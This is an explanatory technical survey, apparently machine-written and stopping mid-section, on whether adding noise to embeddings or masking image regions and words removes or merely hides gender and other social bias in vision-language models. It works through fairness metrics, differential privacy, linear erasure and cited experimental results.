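# Noise in embeddings and masking of image regions or words as ways to reduce social bias in vision-language models

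## How vision-language models acquire social bias, and where noise or masks can be applied

A vision-language model (VLM) processes images and text together. People use VLMs to search photo collections, caption pictures and answer questions about them. These models also reproduce stereotypes. A search for "a photo of a CEO" returns mostly men, and captioning models get a person's gender wrong when the setting is associated with the other gender. *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2023) defines social bias as disproportionate weight for or against a person or group, usually in a way that people consider unfair. Model outputs should not improperly depend on protected attributes such as gender, race and age. Datasets usually record these attributes as annotators perceive them, and most reduce gender to two values.

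One family of methods tries to reduce social bias by adding random noise to the model's internal vectors, overwriting parts of those vectors, or hiding regions of the image or words of the text. The central question is whether these methods remove the bias or only make it harder to detect.

### Two types of model

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, gave its name to the CLIP-type model, which scores how well an image and a text match. Its image encoder cuts a photograph into patches, small squares that it handles as single units, and turns each patch into a vector. Layer after layer mixes these vectors, and the last step condenses them into one embedding, a list of numbers that represents the whole picture. The main version that Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, tested uses 512 numbers. A separate text encoder splits a sentence into tokens, which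 are words or pieces of words, and produces an embedding of the same length. As Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, write it, the match score for an image embedding v and a text embedding u is their cosine similarity:

cos(v, u) = (v · u) / (‖v‖ ‖u‖)

If each vector had two numbers instead of 512, v = (3, 4) and u = (4, 3) would have a score of 24 / 25 = 0.96, a close match. Training on 400 million image–text pairs from the web raises the score for true pairs and lowers it for mismatched ones. The model can then classify a photograph without further training by comparing it with descriptions such as "a photo of a guard" and "a photo of a nurse" and choosing the one with the highest score. For image search, it ranks the images in a collection by how well each matches a sentence.

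A generative VLM's image encoder also starts from patches, but its output goes to a language model, which writes the answer one token at a time. In CLIP-Cap, an early captioning system, the language model GPT-2 receives CLIP's image embedding. More recent systems such as LLaVA and Qwen2-VL keep a vector for each patch and pass these visual tokens through the same layers as the text (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026, *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*). In these layers, a mechanism called attention lets each token draw information from other tokens and gives each link a weight. A word in the answer can therefore depend on a patch of the image, the words of the question, or the words already written.

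### From a correlation to a spurious cue

*ViD* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) motivates its method with the example of a female guard whom a generative VLM labels as male. Suppose that nine in ten of the guards in the training photographs are men. A model that writes "man" whenever it detects a guard's uniform is then right nine times in ten, so training reinforces that shortcut. The uniform becomes a proxy, a feature that predicts the protected attribute without being that attribute. When the model is shown a woman in the uniform, it can label her a man even though her face and build suggest otherwise.

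The same correlation that lets an occupation distort the gender word in a caption also lets apparent gender distort a search for an occupation. In a search for "a photo of a guard", women in uniform rank below men in uniform because their apparent gender weakens the match with the occupation. Masking the person's face might improve the search but make the caption worse, because the mask hides the evidence that the guard is a woman and leaves the uniform in view.

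*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) measured how far such correlations in the data carry over into models. LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, and several open versions of CLIP were trained on it. The researchers labelled the perceived gender of about 200 million people in the collection. Roughly 42% of the boxes they drew around people show men and 35% show women. For each of 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" or "client", they took the captions containing the word and computed the share of matching images that show women, leaving out images that show both genders or neither clearly. They also computed how much more closely CLIP matches the word with pictures of women than with pictures of men. The two quantities correlated at 0.75 to 0.84, depending on the test photographs used, and a straight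 line accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation.

This is good evidence that simple co-occurrence matters, but the fit only explains which categories lean towards women or men more than others. It would be just as good if the model exaggerated every lean by the same factor. Nobody in this study retrained a model on altered data, and the results for race were inconclusive because too few concepts occurred with people who were not white. Some false links also come from the captions. Lee and colleagues reproduce a photograph of a woman with a surfboard for which two of five human annotators wrote "man".

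The amount of bias a trained model shows depends heavily on the task. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) tested six generative VLMs. In one task, the model had to choose "his" or "her" to continue a phrase about a professional and a second person in the picture. MiniCPM-o 2.6's error rate was 45 percentage points higher for women than for men, while Phi-3.5-vision's was 36 points higher for men. In free captioning, no model showed a gap above 1.7 points. These gaps are small partly because the scoring counts a caption with no gendered word as correct, so a model that always writes "person" gets a perfect score whatever associations it holds.

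### Social bias and language bias

Related research uses the term "language bias" for a different fault, the tendency to answer from the text and ignore the image. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, give the example of a beach photograph with the caption "Some women are playing __ on the beach." A VLM may fill in "volleyball" because the sentence makes that word likely, although the women in the picture are playing soccer and the men are playing volleyball. The researchers also asked four models simple questions about cases where a text-driven error persisted after the image was supplied. The small model Gemma 3 4B passed 87.5% of the checks on who was doing what but only 16.1% of those that required it to reject the false alternative, so it could identify the right evidence and still accept the wrong reading.

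Language bias refers to how an error arises and need not harm any social group, while social bias refers to the content of an association and its effect on a group, however it arises. Labelling a guard male can be both, if the language model's tendency to follow "guard" with "he" overrides the picture. Social bias can also occur without a language model to write the answer, as in CLIP, whose image search results still favour one gender.

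Giving the image more weight should help if the false link is in the language model, but it could make matters worse if the image encoder has itself learned to connect uniforms with men. Published findings differ on where the bias originates. Zhao and colleagues in *ViD* blame language priors, though they call their causal diagram a conceptual heuristic. Lee and colleagues report an older study of ViLBERT and VisualBERT in which most of the bias came from language, and visual evidence against the stereotype barely reduced it. An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, cite work that traced bias mainly to image features. The source probably varies with the architecture, so a method that works on one model may target the wrong component in another.

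### Where the methods intervene

Each step from pixels to answer offers a place to add noise or hide something.

| Part disturbed | How | When | Targeted or random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image regions | Deletion (black box), blurring | Training or inference | Targeted at faces or people, or random patches |
| Words | Deletion, or replacement with neutral words | Training or inference | Usually targeted at gendered words; can be random |
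| Whole embedding | Noise in all directions | Training or inference | Random values, sometimes on a chosen embedding |
| Embedding coordinates | Deletion, replacement, or noise along chosen directions | Mostly inference | Targeted |
| Attention links | Deletion | Mostly inference | Targeted at a type of link |

A method applied at inference, when a trained model handles new inputs, takes little compute because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Applying a method during training instead changes what the model learns to rely on.

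Words are easier to mask cleanly than image regions. "Weak girl" can become "weak person", and the sentence stays natural. Lee and colleagues warn that blacked-out faces and blurred figures are unnatural inputs that may introduce new spurious correlations. For example, the outline of a box can carry information about the person under it.

*FairNVT* (2026) is a clear example of adding noise to an embedding, though its image experiments use a vision transformer that classifies images and takes no text. The method derives two embeddings from each image, one for the task and one for the sensitive attribute. It adds Gaussian noise in every direction to only the sensitive embedding before the classifier receives it.

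Methods that edit coordinates must first find the ones that carry the attribute. CLIP-clip, which Berg and colleagues used as a baseline, deletes the coordinates that share the most information with gender labels. Jung, Jang and Wang (2024), in *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks*, instead replace such coordinates with average values from images whose gender a classifier could not determine. They fill the gaps because a language model that takes in the embedding needs a fixed number of inputs, and they avoid zeros and noise because these may distort the meaning. An and colleagues first convert the embedding into a larger set of more interpretable units, then switch off those that respond to only one demographic group.

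Attention masks block links between tokens. Before the model converts its raw attention scores into weights, the mask adds minus infinity to the score of each blocked link, so that link's weight becomes zero. *ViD* defines five such masks, including one that lets image tokens attend only to other image tokens and one that lets text tokens attend to the image. None of these operations guarantees by itself that the attribute stops influencing the answer, because the same information may survive in other patches, coordinates or links.

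### Three measures of bias

Most experiments report their results as a gap between groups. Let Ŷ = 1 mean that the model applies the label "guard", let Y = 1 mean that the person really is a guard, and let Z be the protected attribute, with values m and f. The demographic parity gap compares the rates of positive predictions:

Demographic parity gap = |P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = m) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = f)|

If the model labels 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women as guards, the gap is |0.60 − 0.40| = 0.20. The measure does not take into account who is actually a guard, so if the true rates differ between groups, even a perfect classifier has a gap and can only reach zero by making errors. Jung and colleagues average a gap of this form over 52 classes but describe it as a difference in recall. Recall is a different quantity, the share of a class's true members that the model finds.

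The equalized odds gap takes the truth into account. It compares the groups separately among people who are guards (the true positive rate) and people who are not (the false positive rate):

True positive gap = |P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, Z = m) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, Z = f)|

False positive gap = |P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, Z = m) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, Z = f)|

In a hypothetical test set of 100 men and 100 women, 50 people in each group are guards. The model correctly labels 45 of the male guards and 30 of the female guards, and wrongly labels 15 other men and 10 other women as guards. The true positive gap is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, and the false positive gap is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. Some researchers report the larger gap, here 0.30, and others report the average, here 0.20. If the false positives were instead 5 men and 20 women, the model would label 50 people in each group as guards. The demographic parity gap would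 then be zero, but the model would still miss four times as many female guards as male ones.

For image search, Berg and colleagues use MaxSkew@k. They take the k highest-ranked images for a query and compare each group's actual share with its desired share:

Skew of group A at k = ln(actual share of A / desired share of A)

MaxSkew@k is the largest of these values over all groups, and zero is ideal. If seven of the top ten images for "a photo of a guard" show men and the desired share is one half, the skew is ln(0.7 / 0.5) = 0.34 for men and ln(0.3 / 0.5) = −0.51 for women, so MaxSkew@10 is 0.34. Berg and colleagues tested one common version of CLIP on neutral queries such as "a photo of a smart person" and measured an average gender MaxSkew@1000 of 0.233. For a single query, that value would mean that about 63% of the top 1,000 faces were of one gender.

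Comparing MaxSkew values between papers also requires caution. When all groups have equal target shares, the maximum is ln 2 = 0.69 for two groups and ln 7 = 1.95 for seven, so gender and race values are on different scales. An and colleagues multiply their values by 100. Al Sahili and colleagues use the name "Max Skew" for a different formula, based on relative differences between average match scores, and some of their values exceed 4.

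A useless model can do well on all three measures. A search engine that returned faces at random from a balanced collection would have a MaxSkew near zero. In the guard example, a model that found only 30 of the 50 male guards would close the true positive gap without improving results for women. This is levelling down, which narrows a gap by making results worse for the better-served group or for everyone. A bias score is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy for each group.

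### Removal, concealment and three tests

A method removes bias if the output no longer depends on the protected attribute or its proxies, and conceals it if a score improves while the dependence remains or can be restored. This standard applies only where the dependence is improper. A caption may say "woman" because the picture shows a woman, but it should not say "man" just because the picture shows a uniform. Berg and colleagues similarly test only queries that they judge neutral, and they accept that a search for nineteenth-century dockworkers will return mostly men.

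Marin-Llobet and colleagues documented an example of concealed bias in models that had undergone ordinary safety training, without noise or masking. They generated more than 800 images of workers whose gender the viewer cannot determine. When asked to describe what the person was doing, three of four generative VLMs almost always used neutral wording. When asked to guess male or female, all four chose "male" for 88% to 97% of the hairdressers, although 92% of hairdressers in the United States are female. Because the images do not reveal gender and the guesses run against the occupational stereotype, they show a general male default. Counting gendered words in the descriptions would have missed that default almost entirely.

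Three tests help show whether a method has removed an attribute, such as gender or race, or only hidden it. One is to train a classifier, called an attacker, to predict the attribute from the embedding. The attacker's success measures the leakage, and with two equally common groups, 50% accuracy is chance. A low score doesn't prove that the information is gone, because a stronger attacker might still recover it.

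High leakage does not prove harm either, because the model may encode information that does not affect its answer. To test whether the model uses this information, researchers alter the internal signal and check whether the output changes. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* by replacing activations, the values that a layer passes on, and concluded that a model can represent gender without using it.

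The remaining test is whether the output changes when only the attribute changes. In text, researchers can replace "man" with "woman". Photographs are harder because an edit that alters a person's apparent gender tends to alter other things as well. The expected result also depends on the question. If the prompt changes from "Is there a male guard in the photo?" to "Is there a female guard in the photo?", a fair model should change its answer. A model can also pass the test while relying entirely on a proxy. For example, it may write "man" both before and after the edit because the person wears a uniform in both images. To rule that out, researchers have to vary the uniform as well.

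## Theory: what noise and masking can and cannot do to a protected attribute

Simple arithmetic predicts much of what an attacker can recover after noise or masking. It also explains how a bias score can improve while the underlying association remains.

### Noise on a single number

Suppose one coordinate of an embedding tracks apparent gender. Men's values average +m and women's average −m. The groups are equally large, and each is normally distributed with standard deviation s. An attacker trying to guess gender from this coordinate does best by guessing "man" above zero and "woman" below it. The attacker's accuracy is then Φ(m / s), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x.

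Noise injection adds a random value with mean zero and standard deviation n. The group means stay where they were, while the variances (the squared standard deviations) add up:

Best attacker's accuracy = Φ(m / √(s² + n²))

With m = 2 and s = 1, the attacker is right 97.7% of the time. Noise with n = 4 lowers this to Φ(2 / √17) = 68.6%. Stronger noise brings the accuracy closer to 50% but never to 50% exactly. At n = 20 it is 54.0%.

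These figures assume that the attacker sees only one noisy copy of each embedding. If the system draws fresh noise every time it processes a photograph, an attacker can submit the same photograph 50 times and average the results. The noise variance then drops from 16 to 16 / 50 = 0.32, and the accuracy climbs back to Φ(2 / √1.32) = 95.9%. In the image-only experiments of *FairNVT*, averaging 50 draws raised an attacker's accuracy from 52.1% to 92.5%. A system can prevent this by storing one noisy copy and returning it every time, but the attacker can still get independent draws from other photographs of the same person.

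### Why noise needs a target

Suppose the embedding also carries a task signal, such as whether the person is a guard, in another direction and with the same strength (class means of +2 and −2, spread 1). Noise of equal size in all directions weakens both signals equally, so when the attacker's accuracy on gender falls to 68.6%, the best possible accuracy on "guard" also falls to 68.6%.

Noise along the gender direction alone does better, but how much better depends on the angle θ between the two directions. The noise also buries whatever part of the task signal lies along the gender direction:

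Best task accuracy = Φ((m / s) · √(1 − cos²θ · n² / (s² + n²)))

| Where the noise goes (n = 4) | Best accuracy on gender | Best accuracy on "guard" |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| All directions | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| Gender direction only, θ = 90° | 68.6% | 97.7% |
| Gender direction only, θ = 60° | 68.6% | 96.0% |
| Gender direction only, θ = 30° | 68.6% | 86.1% |

Each accuracy applies among people who share the other trait, for example accuracy on gender among guards only. Small angles are likely when the traits are correlated. If most guards are men, the average difference between men's and women's embeddings includes part of the difference between guards and everyone else. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the covariance between embedding and attribute into a part due to the attribute itself and a task-related part, and shows that the task-related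 part grows with the correlation. Targeted noise therefore reduces task accuracy more when the data contain more bias.

Noise added during training, unlike noise added only at inference, makes a classifier learn to rely less on the noisy input. If the inputs are independent and normal within each class, the best classifier weights each one in proportion to m / (s² + n²), where m is half the distance between the class means, s is the input's standard deviation within each class, and n is the standard deviation of the noise. Noise with n = 4 divides the weight of an input with s = 1 by 17. A model trained this way relies less on that input even when the noise is off. But if hair length also reflects gender and the noise does not reach it, training shifts weight onto hair length.

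### How a gap shrinks while its cause remains

A hypothetical model scores each person for the label "guard" and applies the label when the score is above zero. Men's scores average +1 and women's −1, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The model labels 84% of men and 16% of women, a demographic parity gap of 68 percentage points. If added noise raises the standard deviation to 4, the rates become 60% and 40% and the gap falls to 20 percentage points, although men's average score is still 2 higher than women's. Averaging 50 noisy scores per person brings the gap back up to 62 percentage points.

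The improvement comes entirely from making the decisions more random. To see who is worse off as a result, suppose that half of the men and half of the women are guards, and that the model gives a man 1.5 points more than a woman with the same job. Male guards average +2 and female guards +0.5, while other men average −0.5 and other women −2.

| | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, spread 1 | 98% | 69% | 29 points |
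| True positive rate, spread 4 | 69% | 55% | 14 points |
| False positive rate, spread 1 | 31% | 2% | 29 points |
| False positive rate, spread 4 | 45% | 31% | 14 points |

The equalized odds gap halves, but the model finds fewer of the female guards and wrongly labels far more of the other women. Accuracy falls from 83% to 62% in both groups. This is levelling down, since nobody gains and the 1.5-point advantage for men is unchanged. Any method that adds randomness near the output can produce this pattern, but whether real methods do is an empirical question.

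### What masking leaves behind

Masking removes the signal in a patch completely, whereas noise only blurs it. But photographs contain redundant information, so the remaining patches can still reveal a protected attribute. If ten patches each reveal gender and a random mask drops each patch independently with probability 75%, it hides all ten only about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). To hide all ten even half of the time, the mask would have to drop 93% of the image, and a task cue confined to one patch would then survive only 7% of the time.

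Weak cues also add up. Suppose each patch alone gives an attacker 73.6% accuracy and the patches err independently. Ten patches together give 97.7%, because combining them works like averaging noisy draws. With only two or three left unmasked, the attacker still reaches 81% to 86%.

A targeted mask avoids deleting unrelated patches, but it has to cover every patch that reveals the attribute, including the hands, the clothes and perhaps a shadow. It also has to be applied early, because attention mixes information between patches from the first layer on. If the face patches are deleted halfway through the model, information from them remains in other patches.

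Even a perfect mask raises the question of what the model does without the evidence. Suppose that 80% of the people in a captioning model's kitchen photographs are women, and that a particular kitchen photograph shows a man clearly enough to favour "man" by 50 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the evidence:

Odds of "man" = (0.2 / 0.8) × 50 = 12.5, a probability of 93%

When the man in a kitchen image is masked, the model has only its prior for kitchen scenes, which gives "woman" a probability of 80%. If it always picks the more likely word, it calls every masked person in a kitchen a woman and is wrong about all the men. Masking has then replaced a mostly accurate caption with one based only on the stereotype. The model can avoid this by writing "person", but it has to learn to do so, because masking alone doesn't make it abstain.

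Masking the kitchen has the opposite effect. With even prior odds, the same visual evidence gives "man" a probability of 98%, and equally clear evidence of a woman gives "woman" 98%. The setting matters most when the person is hard to see. In this example, the kitchen outweighs the visual evidence for a man whenever that evidence is weaker than 4 to 1. At 3 to 1, the model gives "man" only 43%, and hiding the kitchen raises this to 75%.

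### What a limit on leakage guarantees

The most general guarantee is the data-processing inequality. It states that no calculation on an embedding R can increase the information R holds about an attribute Z. For an output Ŷ that depends on Z only through R,

I(Ŷ; Z) ≤ I(R; Z)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, use this as the rationale for erasure: a model cannot use an attribute that its inputs no longer carry.

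*FairNVT* proves that the demographic parity gap cannot exceed the total variation distance between the two groups' embedding distributions, which is the largest difference between the groups in the probability of any event. When the groups are equally large, this distance is 2A − 1, where A is the best possible attacker's accuracy at predicting group membership from the embedding. If A is 68.6%, no classifier that uses only this embedding can have a gap above 37.2 points, and if A is 50%, the gap must be zero.

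In practice A is unknown, because a trained attacker gives only a lower bound on it. The model's own output can be used to check the attacker. If the demographic parity gap is 20 points, anyone can guess gender from the predicted label alone with 60% accuracy, so an attacker that scores 52% on the same embedding has missed some of the gender information in it.

The bound also fails if information about the protected attribute reaches the output by another path. Noise on one embedding does not affect a prompt that mentions "he", or patch tokens that go to the language model separately.

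Removing gender information from an embedding also does not guarantee equalized odds. In an example adapted from He and colleagues, half of all men and half of all women are guards, and the embedding is a single number, which is 1 for female guards and for men who are not guards, and 0 for everyone else. Half of each gender gets a 1, so no one can infer gender from the embedding alone. A classifier that labels every 1 as "guard" has a demographic parity gap of zero. But it finds every female guard and no male guard, so its equalized odds gap is 100 points. Anyone who knows that a person is a guard can also infer the person's gender from the number.

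### Differential privacy

Differential privacy makes a formal promise about noise. In the standard definition, which Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, restate, a randomized procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one person's record and any set of outcomes E,

P[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ

Small values of ε and δ mean that the result barely depends on any one person's data. For a single embedding, the relevant variant is local differential privacy, which applies the same test to any two possible inputs.

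The Gaussian mechanism achieves this in two steps. Clipping shortens every embedding that exceeds a length C, so that no two embeddings can differ by more than Δ = 2C. Without this step, one extreme embedding could remain recognizable under any fixed amount of noise. The mechanism then adds normal noise to every coordinate. *Ball Differential Privacy* (2026) gives the usual sufficient amount:

σ ≥ (Δ / ε) · √(2 ln(1.25 / δ))

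With C = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ must be about 9.7. For a 512-dimensional embedding, the noise vector is then typically about 220 times as long as the longest permitted embedding.

Dong and colleagues describe the same protection as the difficulty of telling apart two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means μ apart, where μ = Δ / σ for the Gaussian mechanism. This is the one-coordinate calculation applied to two people instead of two groups, and the best accuracy is Φ(μ / 2). In the example, μ is 0.21, so the accuracy is at most 54%. The limit holds for every pair of inputs, so it also applies to guessing gender, and the demographic parity gap of any later classifier cannot exceed about 8 points. But it applies equally to guessing who is a guard. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) identifies this as the main weakness of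 local differential privacy, which requires nearly indistinguishable outputs however different the inputs are and often destroys much of an embedding's usefulness.

Repeated release weakens the promise at a known rate. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) states the exact rule for T releases:

μ = √(μ₁² + … + μ_T²)

Fifty releases multiply μ by √50 ≈ 7.1, so the attacker's maximum accuracy in the example rises from 54% to 77%. A system therefore has to count releases to maintain its privacy guarantee. *CityGuard* (2026), a design for finding the same person across city cameras, clips each image embedding, adds fresh noise for every query, tracks the accumulated privacy loss and refuses queries that would exceed a set budget.

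Developers can also apply differential privacy to training, which protects the people in the training data but does little about stereotypes. As He and colleagues note, the definition of differential privacy permits inferences about a person that follow from population-level statistics. If nine in ten guards in the training photographs are men, deleting one photograph hardly changes that proportion, so a model can satisfy the definition and still learn that guards are men.

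### Certified fairness by smoothing

Noise can also help prove that a limited change in an attribute will not alter a decision. *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) introduces LASSI, a method that does this for image-only classifiers. LASSI aims for individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment.

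LASSI first has to define "similar". It uses Glow, a generative model that converts an image into a list of numbers z and can convert the list back into the same image. Subtracting the average list for faces without pale skin from the average for faces with it gives a direction a. Moving along this direction changes the skin tone, and the faces similar to z are those at

z + t · a, with |t| ≤ ε

where ε limits the size of the change. A network trained to map all these faces close together then produces the representation. Training alone proves nothing, so LASSI runs the network many times on slightly noisy inputs and takes the centre of a small ball that contains at least half of the results. This yields a distance d₁ that no similar face can exceed. The final classifier also takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the representation, which yields a radius d₂ within which the vote cannot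 change. If d₁ is smaller than d₂, every face on the line gets the same label. Because both distances come from sampling, the proof holds with a high, chosen probability.

The researchers predicted whether people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, were smiling. Without LASSI, they could certify 0.6% of 312 test images against changes in skin tone. With it, they certified 98.0%, while accuracy fell from 86.3% to 85.9%. LASSI also raised the certified share from zero to 86.5% when they varied skin tone, age and blond hair together.

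This guarantee is stronger than an improved average because it covers infinitely many variations of each face, but it depends heavily on how the researchers define similarity. When they derived the direction from a linear classifier and allowed a different range of movement, the certified share without LASSI rose from 0.6% to 34.0%. Peychev and colleagues acknowledge that Glow may not capture all the faces a human would consider similar and that their method does not guarantee group fairness. They deliberately left out gender. Proxies also remain, because a certificate for skin tone does not cover clothing or background that stays fixed along the line. A certified classifier could still base its decision on a headscarf.

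### Linear erasure

Noise widens the groups' distributions but leaves their means apart, whereas LEACE makes the means equal. Belrose and colleagues, who introduced LEACE, proved that equal group means are necessary and sufficient for linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier can predict the attribute better than a constant guess. In the one-coordinate example, LEACE sets m to zero, so the attacker's accuracy is 50% whatever the spread. Averaging doesn't help the attacker, because LEACE adds no randomness to average away.

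LEACE applies one formula to every embedding x:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − x̄)

Here x̄ is the average embedding. W rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, P picks out the directions that correlate with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result achieves linear guardedness with the smallest average change to the embeddings. For an attribute with two values, this removes a single direction.

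Belrose and colleagues tested the method on short biographies, using the text-only language model BERT. Erasing gender reduced the true positive gap of a profession classifier from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they refitted the classifier to the erased embeddings, the gap rose back to 0.158, even though linear classifiers could no longer detect gender across the whole dataset.

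The guarantee allows this because it equalizes the mean for all men and the mean for all women, whereas the true positive gap compares men and women within one profession. If 18% of men and 2% of women are guards, and guards score 10 points higher than other people on a linear "guard" score that does not otherwise differ by gender, men's average is (0.18 − 0.02) × 10 = 1.6 points higher than women's. To equalize these averages while keeping the 10-point difference, erasure has to put men 1.6 points below women with the same job. He and colleagues prove more generally that when task and attribute are correlated, no embedding with a useful linear task signal can have equal group means both overall and within each task class.

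Their medical example shows the size of the effect, though it concerns treatment history and not a social attribute. They took an image-only model's representations of chest X-rays and erased information about whether the patient had a chest tube, which doctors often insert to treat a collapsed lung. They measured results by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). For detecting collapsed lungs, a linear classifier's AUROC fell from 0.907 to 0.731, while a small neural network's fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. Among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.771. A modified LEACE that equalizes means within each diagnosis raised the linear classifier's AUROC to 0.865 but left the attacker's at 0.767.

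### Nonlinear attackers and proxies

Two groups can have the same mean but different distributions. Suppose that after erasure men's values cluster around −2 and +2 while women's cluster around 0, and each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.5. Both groups average zero, so a linear attacker fails, but an attacker that guesses "man" for any value more than 1 away from zero is correct about 97% of the time.

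Real embeddings have this kind of structure. He and colleagues applied LEACE to the face embeddings of four image encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP, and tested 85 pairs of facial attributes. On new faces, linear attackers reached an average AUROC of only 0.538 to 0.554, while small neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903. Auditors who used only linear attackers would have concluded that the erased attribute was almost gone.

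Nonlinear erasure tries to prevent even nonlinear attackers from recovering the attribute. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder to produce a representation that is statistically independent of the attribute, and a decoder to rebuild the original embedding from that representation and the attribute label. If both goals are met perfectly, the representation keeps everything except the attribute, and no attacker can recover the attribute from it. Ordinary training on finite data may not reach that point. In experiments on text-only language models, the method improves on earlier ones. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can defeat every nonlinear attacker without damaging the embedding, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail.

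An erasure method should be tested against an attacker trained after the method has finished. Working on image-only face recognition, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) found in *TEMPER* that the classifier a method trains against can perform at chance while a newly trained attacker still predicts the attribute. Their own method kept the best attacker they tried at or below 52.5% accuracy on gender and still accepted 82.4% of pairs that showed the same person. They also argue that some loss of recognition accuracy is unavoidable, because an embedding that identifies a person exactly also determines every fixed label attached to that person, including gender.

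Proxies create the same conflict even without identification. The proof by Simai and colleagues assumes that the content worth keeping is independent of the attribute. When it is not, no method can perfectly preserve the content and perfectly erase the attribute, because the content carries information about the attribute. If most guards are men, for example, anyone can infer a guard's likely gender from the job label alone. A method can stop a model from adding further bias, such as favouring men among equally qualified candidates, but it cannot prevent that inference while the model still reports who is a guard.

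## Experiments that add noise to embeddings

Researchers have tested adding noise to embeddings in text classifiers, image classifiers and a text-to-image generator. None of these models captions photographs, answers questions about them or searches them, so the results apply to VLMs only indirectly. The generator is the most similar to a VLM because it processes prompts with CLIP's text encoder.

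### Privacy noise in text classifiers

An early example comes from privacy research. *Differentially Private Representation for NLP* (Lyu, He and Li, 2020) considers a phone that turns a user's text into an embedding and sends it to a server for classification. Someone who intercepts the embedding could train a model to infer the writer's age or gender from it.

To protect the embedding, their text-only method first deletes a random share μ of the words before the language model BERT processes them. It then rescales every number in the embedding to between 0 and 1 and adds a random value from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than a normal distribution. The classifier trains on equally noisy embeddings so that it learns to tolerate the noise.

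Deleting words strengthens the privacy guarantee. Two sentences that differ in one word become identical if the mask happens to delete that word, which it does with probability μ. This lowers the privacy parameter from ε to

ε′ = ln[(1 − μ) · e^ε + μ]

so deleting half of the words lowers ε from 1 to 0.62.

Lyu and colleagues classified the sentiment of customer reviews and the topics of news articles and blog posts. Compared with an unprotected classifier, deleting half of the words and adding noise at ε = 1 lowered accuracy from 85.5% to 83.5% on reviews and from 97.1% to 91.0% on blogs. Noise without deletion barely lowered accuracy, which was still 96.7% on blogs at the strongest setting, ε = 0.05. At that setting, attackers' average accuracy in predicting age and gender fell from 66.1% to 50.3% for bloggers and from 65.3% to 61.6% for reviewers.

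The noise in the experiment was probably weaker than the paper describes. At ε = 0.05, the described noise has a standard deviation of 28 on each coordinate, while the coordinate itself only ranges from 0 to 1. Even if all 768 coordinates of a BERT embedding helped to separate two equally common topics, the best possible accuracy would be about 75%. Yet the classifier picked the right blog topic out of ten almost every time. Lyu and colleagues suggest that BERT resists noise unusually well, but no amount of training can raise accuracy above the limit that this much noise sets.

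They also compared the classifier's accuracy between groups, with mixed results. The gap between male and female reviewers narrowed from 1.6 to 0.5 percentage points, and the gap between younger and older bloggers from 1.5 to 0.1. But the gender gap among bloggers rose from 2.2 to 2.3 points, and the age gap among reviewers from almost zero to 0.3. These tests used noise without word deletion, so they don't show whether masking words makes a classifier fairer.

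Maheshwari, Denis and colleagues (2022), in *Fair NLP Models with Differentially Private Text Encoders*, found an error in the privacy proof. The proof assumes that two rescaled embeddings can differ by at most 1 in total, but each coordinate can differ by 1, so the total can reach 768. The true ε is therefore 38.4, which is 768 times the stated 0.05 and guarantees practically no privacy.

They corrected the method by rescaling each embedding so that the absolute values of its coordinates add up to 1, which limits the total difference between two embeddings to 2. They compared this noise with adversarial training, in which the encoder learns to defeat an attacker that trains alongside it. One task was to classify the sentiment of tweets written in African American or Standard American English, with dialect standing in for race. The researchers skewed the training data so that 80% of the happy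 tweets were in African American English, but kept the test data balanced. Another task was to predict whether people in CelebA were smiling, using 38 written attribute labels instead of the photographs.

| Data | Method | Accuracy | Attacker's accuracy | True positive gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | No remedy | 72.1% | 86.6% | 26.3 |
| Tweets | Noise | 71.5% | 66.3% | 21.2 |
| Tweets | Adversarial training | 75.2% | 88.1% | 5.0 |
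| Tweets | Both | 75.2% | 61.7% | 1.8 |
| CelebA labels | No remedy | 85.7% | 81.3% | 12.3 |
| CelebA labels | Noise | 85.1% | 59.0% | 12.5 |
| CelebA labels | Adversarial training | 85.3% | 87.0% | 7.8 |
| CelebA labels | Both | 84.8% | 65.5% | 2.7 |

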